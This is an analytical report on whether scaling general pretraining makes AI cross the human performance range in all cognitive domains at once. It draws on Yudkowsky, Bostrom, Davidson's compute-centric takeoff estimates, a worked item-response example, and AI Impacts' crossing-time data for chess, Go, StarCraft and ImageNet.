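# Does general pretraining bring AI to human level in all cognitive domains at once?

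## What does the claim say, and where does it come from?

General-purpose AI models learn patterns from very large collections of text, images and other data, and can then attempt many kinds of task, from translation to programming. For most of the past decade, developers made them more capable mainly by enlarging them and training them on more data with more computing power. One view is that, as training grows, such a model will go from below the weakest human adults to above the best human experts at about the same point in most kinds of thinking, including law, mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. This view matters for AI safety because, if it is right, there will be little chance to learn from systems that fall between doing everything poorly and outdoing people at almost everything.

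### Training, scale and the human range

The argument depends on how developers train these models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples (for a language model, mostly human writing) and the model learns to predict them. When its predictions are wrong, a learning algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Text about contract law and text about cell biology adjust the same weights through the same procedure, so a single run can in principle improve many skills.

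Post-training follows pretraining and has narrower aims. Developers show the pretrained model examples of good answers, or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning is easiest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Because developers choose which skills to reward, post-training can improve some subjects more than others, so an argument that all abilities improve together has to depend on pretraining. Pretraining supports that argument less strongly than it did in 2020. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data and computation in the initial training, but gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation while a model works on a problem.

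Scaling means growing the model, its data and its training computation together. Raw computation is a poor measure of this, because a better algorithm gets the same result with less. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Tom Davidson (2023) therefore used "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. If a developer uses four times as much computation as last year, and a new method that needs only a third as much for the same result, effective compute has grown twelvefold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites estimates that the computation behind notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year and that algorithms became 2.83 times more efficient a year, which multiply to about 11.6. This figure is rough, because the same paper argues that many of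 the measured efficiency gains may result from training at larger scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes measuring better algorithms either by how much less computation they need for the same capability or by how much capability rises when computation is held fixed.

In this report, a domain is a group of related cognitive tasks, such as mathematics or law. The human range in a domain runs from a weak adult performer to the best human performers. In mathematics, it might run from an adult who struggles with fractions to a Fields Medal winner. An AI system makes a crossing when it passes through the human range in one domain. Joint crossing, the claim examined here, is that the crossings in most domains happen at nearly the same training scale. The claim does not specify dates for these crossings.

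### Yudkowsky's line from mouse to Einstein

The picture behind the argument predates the models. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and its dangers, explained it in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*. In lectures, he would draw the everyday scale of intelligence as a line from "village idiot" to Einstein. He thought people needed a different scale for talking about AI, one that places mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein all near the left end, with the two humans almost touching, and continues to the right.

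Yudkowsky's reason is anatomical. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls any genetic differences between them "engine tweaks". He thinks human and chimpanzee brains differ far more in design. He adds that a chimp could not tell Einstein from the village idiot, and that our descendants may not see much of a difference either.

The line therefore measures distance between designs, not performance, and it has no units. Two engines of the same design can differ a good deal in power after tuning, so similar designs can still produce very different results. The list of shared organs doesn't determine where the animals belong on the line either, since a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum. Placing the chimp far from the village idiot requires some further view of what sets human brains apart, and in this essay Yudkowsky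 asserts the difference without describing it.

Yudkowsky reports an objection from Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Hofstadter saw the diagram at the 2006 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and said that it seemed wrong to him and that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky gives no reasons for Hofstadter's view and may not have heard any. He put the disagreement down to a "cultural gap". He had come across the idea of a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, when he was twelve, and he expected to find that sort of thing at the right of the scale. He also grants that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy. The two men may well have had different quantities in mind. Einstein is very far from an ordinary person on a scale of achievement in physics, but probably not on a scale of how brains are built.

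The essay's purpose was to stop readers treating Einstein as a ceiling. Yudkowsky writes that human brains evolved for hunting and for arguing over the meat, and that it is remarkable anyone has used one to do physics. The essay is about the space of possible minds. It doesn't discuss pretraining, which did not yet exist in this form, or how long an AI would take to get from one point on the line to another. One of its examples even counts against the claim that AI will reach human level in all domains at once. Yudkowsky notes that a human brain needs its full power, with trillions of synapses firing, to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. If evolution fitted the brain well to some tasks and this badly to others, human level should be easy for a machine to reach in some domains and hard in others.

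### Bostrom's turn from distance to speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the diagram into a discussion of takeoff in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff there means the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom expressed the speed as a fraction:

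rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter with that effort. The diagram concerns recalcitrance. If Einstein is only just past the village idiot on the diagram, a project that took decades to reach the village idiot's level would need little further improvement to reach Einstein's, and would soon get there. Bostrom wrote beneath his own version of the diagram that building a machine as smart as a village idiot will almost certainly take longer than improving that machine until it is much smarter than any human.

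Yudkowsky also moved from distance on the intelligence scale to time, in another text that Bostrom quotes. In it, an "AI arrow" creeps up the scale past mice and chimpanzees, still looks dumb to its observers, and then crosses from below the village idiot to above Einstein in about a month. Yudkowsky conceded in 2025 that he had been wrong about how long this stretch would take. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group on the chapter, pointed out that the passage explains why people might fail to notice progress in a system that still seems stupid, but not why the progress itself should be easy. Bostrom told the story again in a TED talk, from which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published an excerpt. "The train doesn't stop at humanville station," he said. In this version, AI takes many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse,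 many more to reach a chimpanzee's and still more to reach the village idiot's, then passes the physicist Ed Witten a few moments later.

In his review of the book, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) agreed that the gap between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between man and mouse, and he called the point important. But he denied that this shows the last step, from village idiot to Einstein, will be quick. He argued that scientists know less about the mental processes that made Einstein exceptional than about those everyone shares, because the exceptional ones are much rarer, so even a short step can take a long time.

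Davis also objected that Bostrom treats intelligence as a quantity with a single value. Davis wrote that Bostrom would presumably call this a simplification, but that the expectation of a quick passage beyond human level depends on it rather strongly. This objection matters more for joint crossing than the one about time. Bostrom's graph has one vertical axis, system capability, and one horizontal line for the human baseline. It can't show a system that is better than Einstein at algebra but worse than a child at reading a diagram. Because one curve represents every ability, they all reach human level at once by construction, but a defender of joint crossing would have to show that this happens.

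Bostrom describes one mechanism that comes closer to an argument. He imagines an AI made of two parts, a collection of specialised problem-solving techniques and a general-purpose reasoner. While the reasoner is weak, its solutions are always worse than the specialised ones, so it adds nothing. Once it overtakes the specialised techniques, the whole system starts to improve as fast as the reasoner does. He offers this as a possibility, to show how progress might suddenly become easy, and does not predict that AI will be built this way.

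### A candidate for the general learner

In another passage, Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old and then, within weeks, masters the contents of the Library of Congress. A participant in *Superintelligence 6* asked why such a machine would not already have read most of the internet while learning to read. Language models have developed more as the questioner suggested, since developers train them on text from the start and their skills appear during that training.

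OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned by predicting text. It could then translate, answer questions, do simple arithmetic and write passable prose, often after seeing only a few examples in the user's request. Its successors improved on many tests at once. A later editor's note to the *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers, credits GPT-4 with writing programs and poetry, playing chess, and outscoring 89% of humans on American exams for entry to college, law school and the legal profession. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by early 2026 leading models scored over 90% on undergraduate-level exams in subjects from chemistry to law and over 80% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The report also calls the models' abilities "jagged" because the same systems fail at some basic tasks.

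Pretrained models were a real example of the older idea of a single general learner. They had one main training procedure, and they got better at both law and chemistry as developers scaled them up, without a separate project for each. This is evidence that progress in different domains has a common cause. It is much weaker evidence that AI will reach human level in every domain at once, because two scores can rise together for years even if one started much closer to human level.

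The full argument is therefore a reconstruction from several authors. Yudkowsky contributed the idea that the human range is narrow, as a claim about brain designs in his 2008 essay and as a claim about time in the passage that Bostrom quotes. Bostrom put the range on a graph of capability against time and drew the conclusion about takeoff. OpenAI and its competitors built a plausible general learner. More recent introductions repeat parts of the case. For example, AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, suggests that "maybe" human intelligence fills only a small window in the range of possible intelligences, and that AI would then pass the window quickly. It does not discuss whether the window is in the same place for law as for mathematics. None of the older texts contains the inference that joins these pieces, which is that a pretrained model that improves at many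 things will reach human level in most domains at one scale, so it would be unfair to hold Yudkowsky's 2008 essay to it.

### Narrow, joint and abrupt

This history mixes three different claims. The first is that the human range is narrow, so in any given domain the best performers are only slightly above the weakest on the scale of ability an AI has to climb. The second, joint crossing, is that AI reaches human level in all cognitive domains at once. The third, abruptness, is that AI passes through the whole human range in little calendar time.

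The human range can be narrow in each domain even if AI doesn't cross it in all domains at once. A reservoir rising over a village on a valley side illustrates this. The water level represents the scale of training, and each house represents a domain, with the weak adult at the doorstep and the best human at the roof ridge. Every house measures 8 metres from doorstep to ridge, which is a small part of the water's climb. But the lowest doorstep is 10 metres above the valley floor and the highest is 90 metres above it, so after covering the lowest house, the water must rise another 80 metres to cover the highest. The houses would flood together if they all stood on level ground, but measuring a single house can't show whether they do.

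Joint crossing means that AI goes from below the weakest humans to above the best in most domains at about the same point in scaling. This requires the range of human ability to be narrow and to begin at about the same point in each domain. If the ranges began together but were wide, a system would enter all of them at once, then remain better than weak performers and worse than strong ones for a long span of scaling.

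Davidson estimated a related gap in his forum summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*. His best guess is that training AI that could readily perform all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times more effective compute than training AI that could readily perform 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Automating a task is a different test from passing the best human at it, but someone who believes AI will reach human level in all domains at once should expect a much smaller factor. How abrupt the change is also depends on how fast effective compute grows. At about twelvefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes a little under four years, but if effective compute only doubled each year, it would take more than thirteen.

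## What premises does the argument need?

The argument for joint crossing starts from how developers train AI and ends with a claim about when AI overtakes people. It needs five premises:

1. One learner improves in every domain through the same training.
2. The training reaches every domain, because the data cover it or because learning in other domains transfers to it.
3. A shared ability, a single underlying quantity, largely determines how well the learner does in each domain.
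4. The human range is narrow on that ability, so a small increase takes a system from the level of a weak adult to that of the best experts.
5. The thresholds are aligned, meaning that human level in different domains corresponds to about the same amount of the shared ability.

If all five premises hold and more training keeps raising the shared ability, the model will reach the human range in most domains at about the same scale and soon surpass it in all of them.

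### What fails without each premise

If no single system learns all the domains, scaling up one system doesn't improve the others. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess, so its progress was no reason to expect progress in translation. If all AI programs were like Deep Blue, AI might still reach human level in many domains around the same time, but only if many separate projects happened to succeed together.

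If the training doesn't cover every domain, the conclusion applies only to the domains it does cover. Mathematics has many textbooks with worked solutions, but hardly anyone writes down how an experienced buyer can tell that a supplier is bluffing, so a model would have to get that skill from other things it has learned. Joint crossing is a claim about most domains, so it can still be true with a few gaps like this, but not if a large share of cognitive work depends on skills that people rarely record.

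Without a shared ability, training could still improve every domain, but through separate mechanisms and at different rates. Scores in law and geometry would both rise, but a model's law score would be a poor guide to when it will reach human level in geometry. The model might still reach human level in every domain at once, but nobody would have a reason to predict it.

Without a narrow range of human ability, AI could still cross that range in every domain at the same time, but each crossing would take a long time. People could use that time to study systems of roughly human ability, an opportunity that crossing in every domain at once is supposed to rule out.

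Without aligned thresholds, AI reaches the human range at different points in different domains, even if that range is narrow in each. So for much of its development, AI is above the best people in some domains and below the weakest in others.

The premises about the learner and its data are mostly reasons to believe in the shared ability. A model that learns from material on every subject could plausibly develop something that helps with all of them. The premises about the human range and the thresholds concern people as much as AI. They are about where human performance falls on the AI's scale, which nobody can establish by studying only how a model learns.

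If the human range is narrow in every domain, it is easier to show that the ranges line up across domains. A defender only has to show that the expert thresholds coincide, since the thresholds for weak adults can't be far below them, whereas with wide ranges the defender has to show the same for the weak-adult thresholds too. But narrow ranges can still be at different levels in different domains.

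### A shared ability with different thresholds

A simple equation makes this last point exact. It resembles those of item response theory, which exam designers use to place students and questions on one scale. Let θ (theta) be the amount of shared ability an AI system has. Each domain j has a difficulty, d_j, and a steepness, a_j. The system's score in the domain, as a fraction of full marks, is:

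score in domain j = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ − d_j)))

This is an S-shaped curve. The score is near zero when ability is far below the difficulty, one half when the two are equal, and near one when ability is far above. With a steepness of 1, a system one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a system two units above scores 88%. With a greater steepness, the same rise in score takes a smaller increase in ability.

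Suppose that a person scores h_j in the domain. The AI matches that person when its own score equals h_j. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives h_j / (1 − h_j) = exp(a_j(θ − d_j)). Taking logarithms then gives the ability at which the match happens:

θ*_j = d_j + ln(h_j / (1 − h_j)) / a_j

So the point at which AI matches people in a domain depends on how hard the domain is for AI and how well people do in it. Nothing in the equation makes these two factors offset each other.

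In an invented example, three domains, A, B and C, each have a steepness of 1. Experts score 80% in A and B and 90% in C, and weak adults score 30% in all three.

| Domain | Difficulty for AI | Expert score | Ability at which AI matches a weak adult | Ability at which AI matches an expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | −0.85 | 1.39 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 2.39 |
| C | 3 | 0.9 | 2.15 | 5.20 |

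The AI matches the expert in A at θ = 1.39 and the expert in C at θ = 5.20, a gap of 3.81. If θ rises by 1 for every tenfold increase in effective compute, the AI needs about 6,500 times as much effective compute to match the expert in C as it needed in A. This gap exists even though a single ability explains every score in all three domains, a closer fit than real systems could show. A shared ability therefore does not bring the AI to expert level in every domain at once unless the experts' thresholds also fall at about the same θ.

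In domain A, the AI goes from the weak adult's level to the expert's in 2.23 units, or about a 170-fold increase in effective compute. The expert thresholds are spread over 1.7 times as many units. When the AI equals the expert in A, it scores about 60% in B and only 17% in C, which is well below the weak adult's score in C. It enters the human range in C only after it has left the human range in A.

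Making the human range narrower doesn't bring the thresholds together. If the steepness is 4 in every domain instead of 1, the crossing in A takes less than a fourfold increase in effective compute, which most people would call narrow. The expert thresholds are then 0.35, 1.35 and 3.55, and matching the expert in C still takes about 1,600 times as much effective compute as matching the expert in A. Someone who watched the AI pass abruptly through the human range in A might reasonably expect the same everywhere soon, but the AI would still need far more effective compute to do so in C.

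The thresholds would coincide if domains that are hard for AI were hard for people to the same degree. With the difficulties in the table, all three expert thresholds fall at 1.39 if experts score 80% in A, 60% in B and 17% in C, which are the AI's own scores at that level of ability. For the thresholds to coincide, human experts would therefore have to perform like another AI system on the same scale, with the same strengths and weaknesses. That is a strong assumption, especially because the best mathematician and the best lawyer are different people, each with decades of practice in one field.

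The example also shows that correlations between tests can fail to reveal how far apart the crossings are. If researchers gave the three tests to many AI systems with different amounts of θ, the systems would rank in the same order on each test. Factor analyses, which look for a shared ability behind such patterns, could find one here even though the crossings are thousands of times apart in effective compute.

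*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fits the same equation to real data, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI. The fit estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. The paper acknowledges that a single number can't fully capture what a model can do. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained about 81% of the variation in scores on average, and for those with more than 25 it explained about 71%. But Claude models did better than the equation predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while some Gemini models showed the reverse. The equation is a fair first approximation, but the fit uses only the scores of AI models. To find the crossings, someone would have to add a human score for each benchmark and calculate the matching points.

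The fit also shows why "narrow" needs a unit. Multiplying every capability and difficulty by the same number, and dividing the slopes by it, leaves the predicted scores unchanged. So does adding the same amount to all the capabilities and difficulties. The researchers therefore fixed the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A human range of two units can be called narrow only if it is converted to effective compute or compared with the spread between domains. For joint crossing, the relevant comparison is with the spread between domains, because it doesn't depend on the unit.

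The compute figures in the worked example depend on the assumed exchange rate. If θ rose by 2 for each tenfold increase in effective compute, the 6,500-fold spread would shrink to about 80-fold and the 170-fold width to about 13-fold, but the spread would still be 1.7 times the width on a logarithmic scale. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. If effective compute grew about twelvefold a year over the same period, each unit took roughly a hundredfold increase. This conversion is crude because some of the gains came from post-training and from methods that estimates of training compute may miss.

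### Davidson's effective FLOP gap

Davidson tried to estimate the real spread in 2023, though he was asking how fast AI would transform the economy, not whether it would reach human level in all domains at once. His best guess was the 10,000-fold increase mentioned earlier, from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can readily perform all of them. He calls this the "effective FLOP gap". A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the number of FLOPs it uses. He thought anything from about 10-fold to 100 million-fold was plausible.

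Each task counts in proportion to what people earned by doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to make the necessary changes to their work and could do so within a year. Davidson chose 20% as the starting point because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for 5%, while AI that did 50% might already be transforming the economy. He admits the choice is fairly arbitrary.

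Davidson explains the gap with an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec that works much like the reservoir. Tasks form a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands and science on the peaks, and AI's abilities are a rising tide. Area represents economic value, and height corresponds to the matching point in the equation. The gap is the rise in water level between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it. If the land were flat, AI would go from 20% of tasks to 100% with no extra compute. If the three invented domains had equal value, their gap would be 6,500-fold, which is close to Davidson's figure only by coincidence.

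The gap is an imperfect measure of joint crossing. It starts at 20%, so it leaves out how far apart the easiest tasks are. It ends at the level of a human professional, not the best human. The tasks can also be split among several AI systems, while joint crossing concerns one general learner. If a specialised system handles the tasks that a general model finds hardest, the gap will be smaller than the spread for the general model alone.

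The full version of the study, the *Takeoff speeds report*, goes through the evidence and gives each kind a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | What it suggests about the gap | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Total compute needed for full automation | Sets an upper limit | 5 |
| Practical barriers to automating part of a job | Smaller than otherwise | 4 |
| Differences between domains | Over 1,000-fold, best guess 100,000-fold | 4 |
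| Improvement within one domain | Over 10,000-fold, best guess 100,000-fold | 3 |
| Brain size and IQ among humans | Best guess 100- to 1,000-fold, 3-fold plausible | 3 |
| Abilities of AI at the time | Limits how early the 20% point could come | 3 |
| Brain size across animals | Best guess 1,000-fold, 10-fold plausible | 2 |
| Tasks that take a long time to learn from | Over 100,000-fold | 2 |

The case for a small gap starts with comparisons of brain size. Davidson estimated that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. He extrapolated this far beyond any data to estimate that an AI model ten times larger would gain about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. A model ten times larger also needs about ten times as much data, so training it would take about 100 times as much compute. Comparing humans with chimpanzees supports a similar conclusion. Human brains are only about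 three times larger, so if chimps could do less than 20% of human cognitive work, a modest increase in scale might be enough to do the rest.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson points out that most of this evidence treats intelligence as one-dimensional and ignores that AI may be much better suited to some tasks than to others. He is right, but the worked example shows that using a single dimension isn't the main problem. The brain comparisons show at most how wide the human range is. To conclude from them that the gap is small, Davidson has to assume that tasks hard for AI are also hard for people, which is the alignment premise again. He gives a counterexample himself, a calculator, which can multiply seven-digit numbers that a person with an IQ of 45 couldn't multiply mentally but can do almost nothing else.

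His other argument for a small gap is that a worker's tasks are interdependent, so handing only a few of them to a machine can take years of reorganisation. A footnote in the *Takeoff speeds report* gives a toy model with 100 basic tasks. Each job needs 90 of them, and nobody can automate any part of a job until AI can do 80 of its 90 tasks. If AI masters the basic tasks one by one in random order, no part of a typical job is automated until AI can do about 89 of the 100. Nearly every job is fully automated only as AI masters the last few tasks.

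In this example, AI automates most jobs at about the same time, even though it learned the underlying skills one at a time. The mechanism could therefore make the economic change sudden, but it isn't evidence that AI reaches human level in all domains at once. It is also a reason to distrust economic data on this question, because AI could reach human level in one domain after another without the data showing it until the last few.

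The case for a large gap rests on differences between tasks. AI has an advantage on tasks that resemble predicting text, have many examples to learn from, reward memorising a lot of information, or have answers that are easier to check than to find. Other tasks have none of these features. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* offers a historical parallel. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks that workers did in 1700, when most people farmed, with methods that left them far from automating the rest.

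Davidson based his numbers on Lukas Finnveden's extrapolations of how GPT models would improve with scale. In one extrapolation, the first benchmark passes a score of 90% with about 10,000 times less training compute than the last, and in another, with about 100,000 times less. Davidson lowered the figure because newer training methods get more from each unit of compute, then raised it 100-fold because the tasks people do for pay vary much more than language tests. Test designers also aim for questions that are neither trivial nor impossible for current models, which makes benchmarks look closer together than real tasks are. The adjustments are guesses, but this evidence at least compares domains with each other, though measured gaps between domains do so more directly.

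The type of training can widen the gap further. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, was about the same size as OpenAI's first GPT model, but its training took roughly 20,000 times as much compute, partly because it learned by playing long games and had to wait for feedback on its choices. Davidson applied the same reasoning to work tasks. If some give useful feedback after ten seconds and others only after a month, the slow ones could need about 100,000 times as much compute for a model of the same size. He gave this argument little weight because he wasn't sure the difference would apply to the systems that matter.

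### Did Davidson underestimate the gap?

A reviewer of Davidson's draft thought he probably had. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer describes the gap as the difference between the easiest and the hardest economically useful task for AI, and objects to using evidence about improvement within one domain. Davidson had used the board game Go, where he estimated that going from an intermediate amateur to the best player in the world takes about 4 to 9 doublings of training compute. The reviewer replies that AI had already crossed the whole human range in many domains while it had barely started on others, so the compute needed to cross that range in one domain doesn't show how much more is needed to cross it in another.

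This criticism is correct, as the equation shows. The Go figure measures the width of a crossing and the gap measures the spread between crossings, so either can be large while the other is small. The published report warns that estimates from a single domain will be too low, but it still gives them a weight of 3.

The reviewer also objects to how Davidson combines the estimates, because several are lower bounds and averaging lower bounds makes little sense. If one good argument shows that the gap is at least 1,000-fold and another that it is at least 100,000-fold, the answer is at least 100,000-fold. Some of the sources of difficulty might also multiply. If the hardest game-like tasks need 10,000 times as much compute as the easiest ones, and game-like tasks as a group need 10,000 times as much as language tasks, the full gap could be 100 million-fold. Taking the highest lower bound is sound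 when the bounds are firm, but Davidson's are rough guesses, and the largest of several rough guesses will tend to be too high. Still, his best guess of 10,000-fold is lower than the estimate he drew from differences between domains, which is the most relevant evidence he had.

The reviewer adds that the history of brains may mislead because AI has a different design. Other primates' brains are built much like ours, so the reviewer would expect a scaled-up one to pass humans roughly "all at once", within a factor of two or so in size. AI will probably become useful in many domains before it passes people in all of them. In terms of the five premises, a common design would align the thresholds, and AI doesn't share ours. The reviewer grants that this isn't conclusive, because an AI far ahead in enough domains might find ways around its weaknesses in the rest, much as people who can't outrun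 a cheetah can build a car.

Later versions of the estimate stay close to the original. When Davidson ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions, the median gap was about 2,000-fold, mainly because he discarded combinations that implied AI could already do more work than it evidently could. An undated set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, calls this gap the "difficulty gap" and puts the median between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold. *GATE* (2025), a later economic model of AI automation, also links effective compute to the tasks AI can automate. None of these sources provides a new measurement of how far apart the thresholds are.

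The estimate does depend on how hard one thinks full automation is. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses a median requirement of 10^36 FLOP for the training run, assuming 2020 algorithms. If 10^30 would be enough, Davidson's best guess for the gap falls to between 100- and 1,000-fold, because the AI of 2022 would already be closer to full automation. If the requirement is 10^38 or more, his best guess rises to between 100,000- and 1,000,000-fold. Someone who has since come to expect full automation with much less compute should therefore expect a smaller gap. How long AI takes to cross the gap also depends on a further premise about how fast effective compute grows.

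## Is the human range narrow?

AI can reach human level in all domains at once only if the human range is narrow. The usual case for a narrow range is Yudkowsky's argument that people's brains are nearly alike. Evolutionary time seems to support him, since millions of years of evolution separate humans from the ancestor they share with chimpanzees, but no evolutionary step separates an ordinary person from Einstein. On this view, a project that had matched an ordinary person would have almost nothing left to do to match Einstein.

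### From similar brains to little effort

*The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, disputes this reasoning. It separates performance (how well a mind does tasks) from development effort (how hard it is to build a machine that does them equally well). Similarity between brains is not direct evidence about either. Runners have nearly identical bodies, but the fastest run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre ones. A brain-dead patient often has much the same brain architecture as a healthy person, but nobody would conclude that an AI at the patient's level needed little more work to match a healthy person.

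The inference also assumes that the AI resembles a brain. A system that equals a weak adult on a law exam may work differently from that adult. Even if a few small genetic changes would have made the adult an expert, the AI's developers can't apply those changes to a neural network. They have to find other improvements, and they can't estimate from human genetics how many they will need.

The range looks wide when measured by performance. AI Impacts cites a 1957 finding by William Shockley that the best researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one round of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored nothing while someone scored 100. These people were all good enough to be in the field. But AI Impacts concedes that practice and non-cognitive skills may explain much of the difference.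 Small advantages can also multiply into large differences in output. For example, a researcher who is a third better than a colleague at each of eight steps in producing a paper will produce about ten times as many papers.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has a more general reason for distrusting both inferences. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection takes time to remove them, so a population always carries a stock of them. Its size depends on how often mutations arise, how harmful they are and how strongly selection acts against them. If some of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in ability because they carry different numbers of them. This would be true whether the human brain were easy or almost impossible to improve. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but that doesn't show that the machine was easy to design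 or that adding a random part would make it better.

AI could cross the range of human ability quickly even if that range is wide, or slowly even though human brains are similar. If an AI system is weak because of a fault, such as a bug in its training code, one repair could improve it a lot. If it is weak because its design is limited, comparing it with people doesn't help predict how quickly it will improve.

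### Crossing times in single tasks

A more direct test is how long AI took to cross the human range in tasks where it has already done so. AI Impacts (2020) published a series of such estimates.

| Task | Start of the crossing | End of the crossing | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957, beginner | 2006, above the best human rating | 49 |
| Go | Before 1987, beginner | 2017, above the best human | Over 30 |
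| StarCraft | 1998, beginner | 2018, strong professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet image classification | 2012, untrained person | 2015, practised person | 3 |

The chess dates depend on Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when a player loses. A beginner has about 800, and the highest human rating in the data is 2882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives the first complete chess program a rating of about 800 in 1957. That number comes from a graph with no stated source, and another graph, also unsourced, puts a machine above 1000 by about 1950. AI Impacts used the later date to avoid overstating how long the crossing took. It chose 2006 as the end because the program Rybka was rated 2902 that year. Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove it was the stronger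 player overall.

Between 1957 and 2006, the best chess programs gained about 43 rating points a year. By 2020 the top rating was 3558, so they gained about 47 points a year after they left the human range. The early ratings are rough, but progress does not seem to have sped up or slowed down much when programs reached human level.

In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace (2020) could only make informed guesses about the early years, because the first programs didn't play in tournaments. The date when AI passed the best human players is more certain, since AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. By October, a newer version was winning 89 out of 100 games against the May version.

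The StarCraft estimate has weaker evidence for both its start and end dates. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) took the start date from private conversations with people who write programs for the game. The end date is that of AlphaStar's victory over MaNa, a professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's world circuit. AlphaStar was therefore playing at a high professional level, but may still have been worse than the best human. It was also playing StarCraft II, the sequel to the 1998 game.

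ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. A contestant gets five guesses at what each picture contains and is marked correct if any guess is right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based the untrained level on five people, who scored from 74% to 89% with a median of 81%. The trained level was the 94.9% scored by one person who had practised the categories. AlexNet, a neural network, passed the untrained level in 2012 with 84.7%, and another network reached 95.5% in 2015. People don't compete seriously at this task, so the practised person's score is probably a long way below what a talented human could achieve. The three years between the two networks' results are therefore not comparable with the time AI takes to go from beginner to world champion level.

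Even the last part of the human range can take AI a long time to cross. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, examined programs that look for a common eye disease in photographs. Eye doctors caught about 82% of cases on average and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A program from 1996 caught 88.4% and cleared 83.5%, so it already beat the doctors at catching cases. In 2016, a Google program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%, which put it on a par with eight eye doctors. Johnson estimates that the crossing took about ten years, although these two results are twenty years apart.

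These histories are evidence against AI crossing the human range in days or months, at least for specialised programs. They are weaker evidence about how much training scale a crossing takes, because the years include time spent waiting for faster chips and better methods. Davidson's figure for Go is at most nine doublings of training compute from an intermediate amateur to the best player. That is about a 500-fold increase, which a well-funded developer could buy fairly quickly once it had the right method. The human range in Go may therefore have been fairly narrow in compute, even though programs took years to cross it.

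### Would a general system cross faster?

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, considered whether a general AI would behave like the specialised programs. Her starting point was that if many skills each improve gradually and pass through the human range at different times, combining them won't make general performance rise much faster. If ten skills each take 20 years to cross the range, and a new one starts every five years, the first begins in year 0 and the last finishes in year 65. Average performance therefore takes more than three times as long to cross as any single skill. If all ten started together, the average would take 20 years, the same as each skill.

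Grace gave two reasons why a general system might be different. Progress in chess and Go may have come mostly from faster hardware, while progress in general AI may come from better algorithms or more training data. The methods human brains use may also gain much more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Each doubling of hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program, and Grace roughly estimated what doubling the size of a human brain would add.

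The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, and brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%. Doubling a brain's size is therefore a change of about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying by one third gives a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence. Grace assumed that chess skill would rise half as much, by one standard deviation, or about 300 Elo points. This is 5 to 10 times what a chess program gains from a doubling.

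The gap between a beginner and Magnus Carlsen is about 2,100 chess rating points. A system that gains 300 points each time its hardware doubles would need 7 doublings to cover that gap, or 128 times as much hardware. At 60 points per doubling it would need 35 doublings, or about 34 billion times as much hardware, and at 30 points it would need 70 doublings. Whether the human range is narrow therefore depends on how much a system improves with each doubling.

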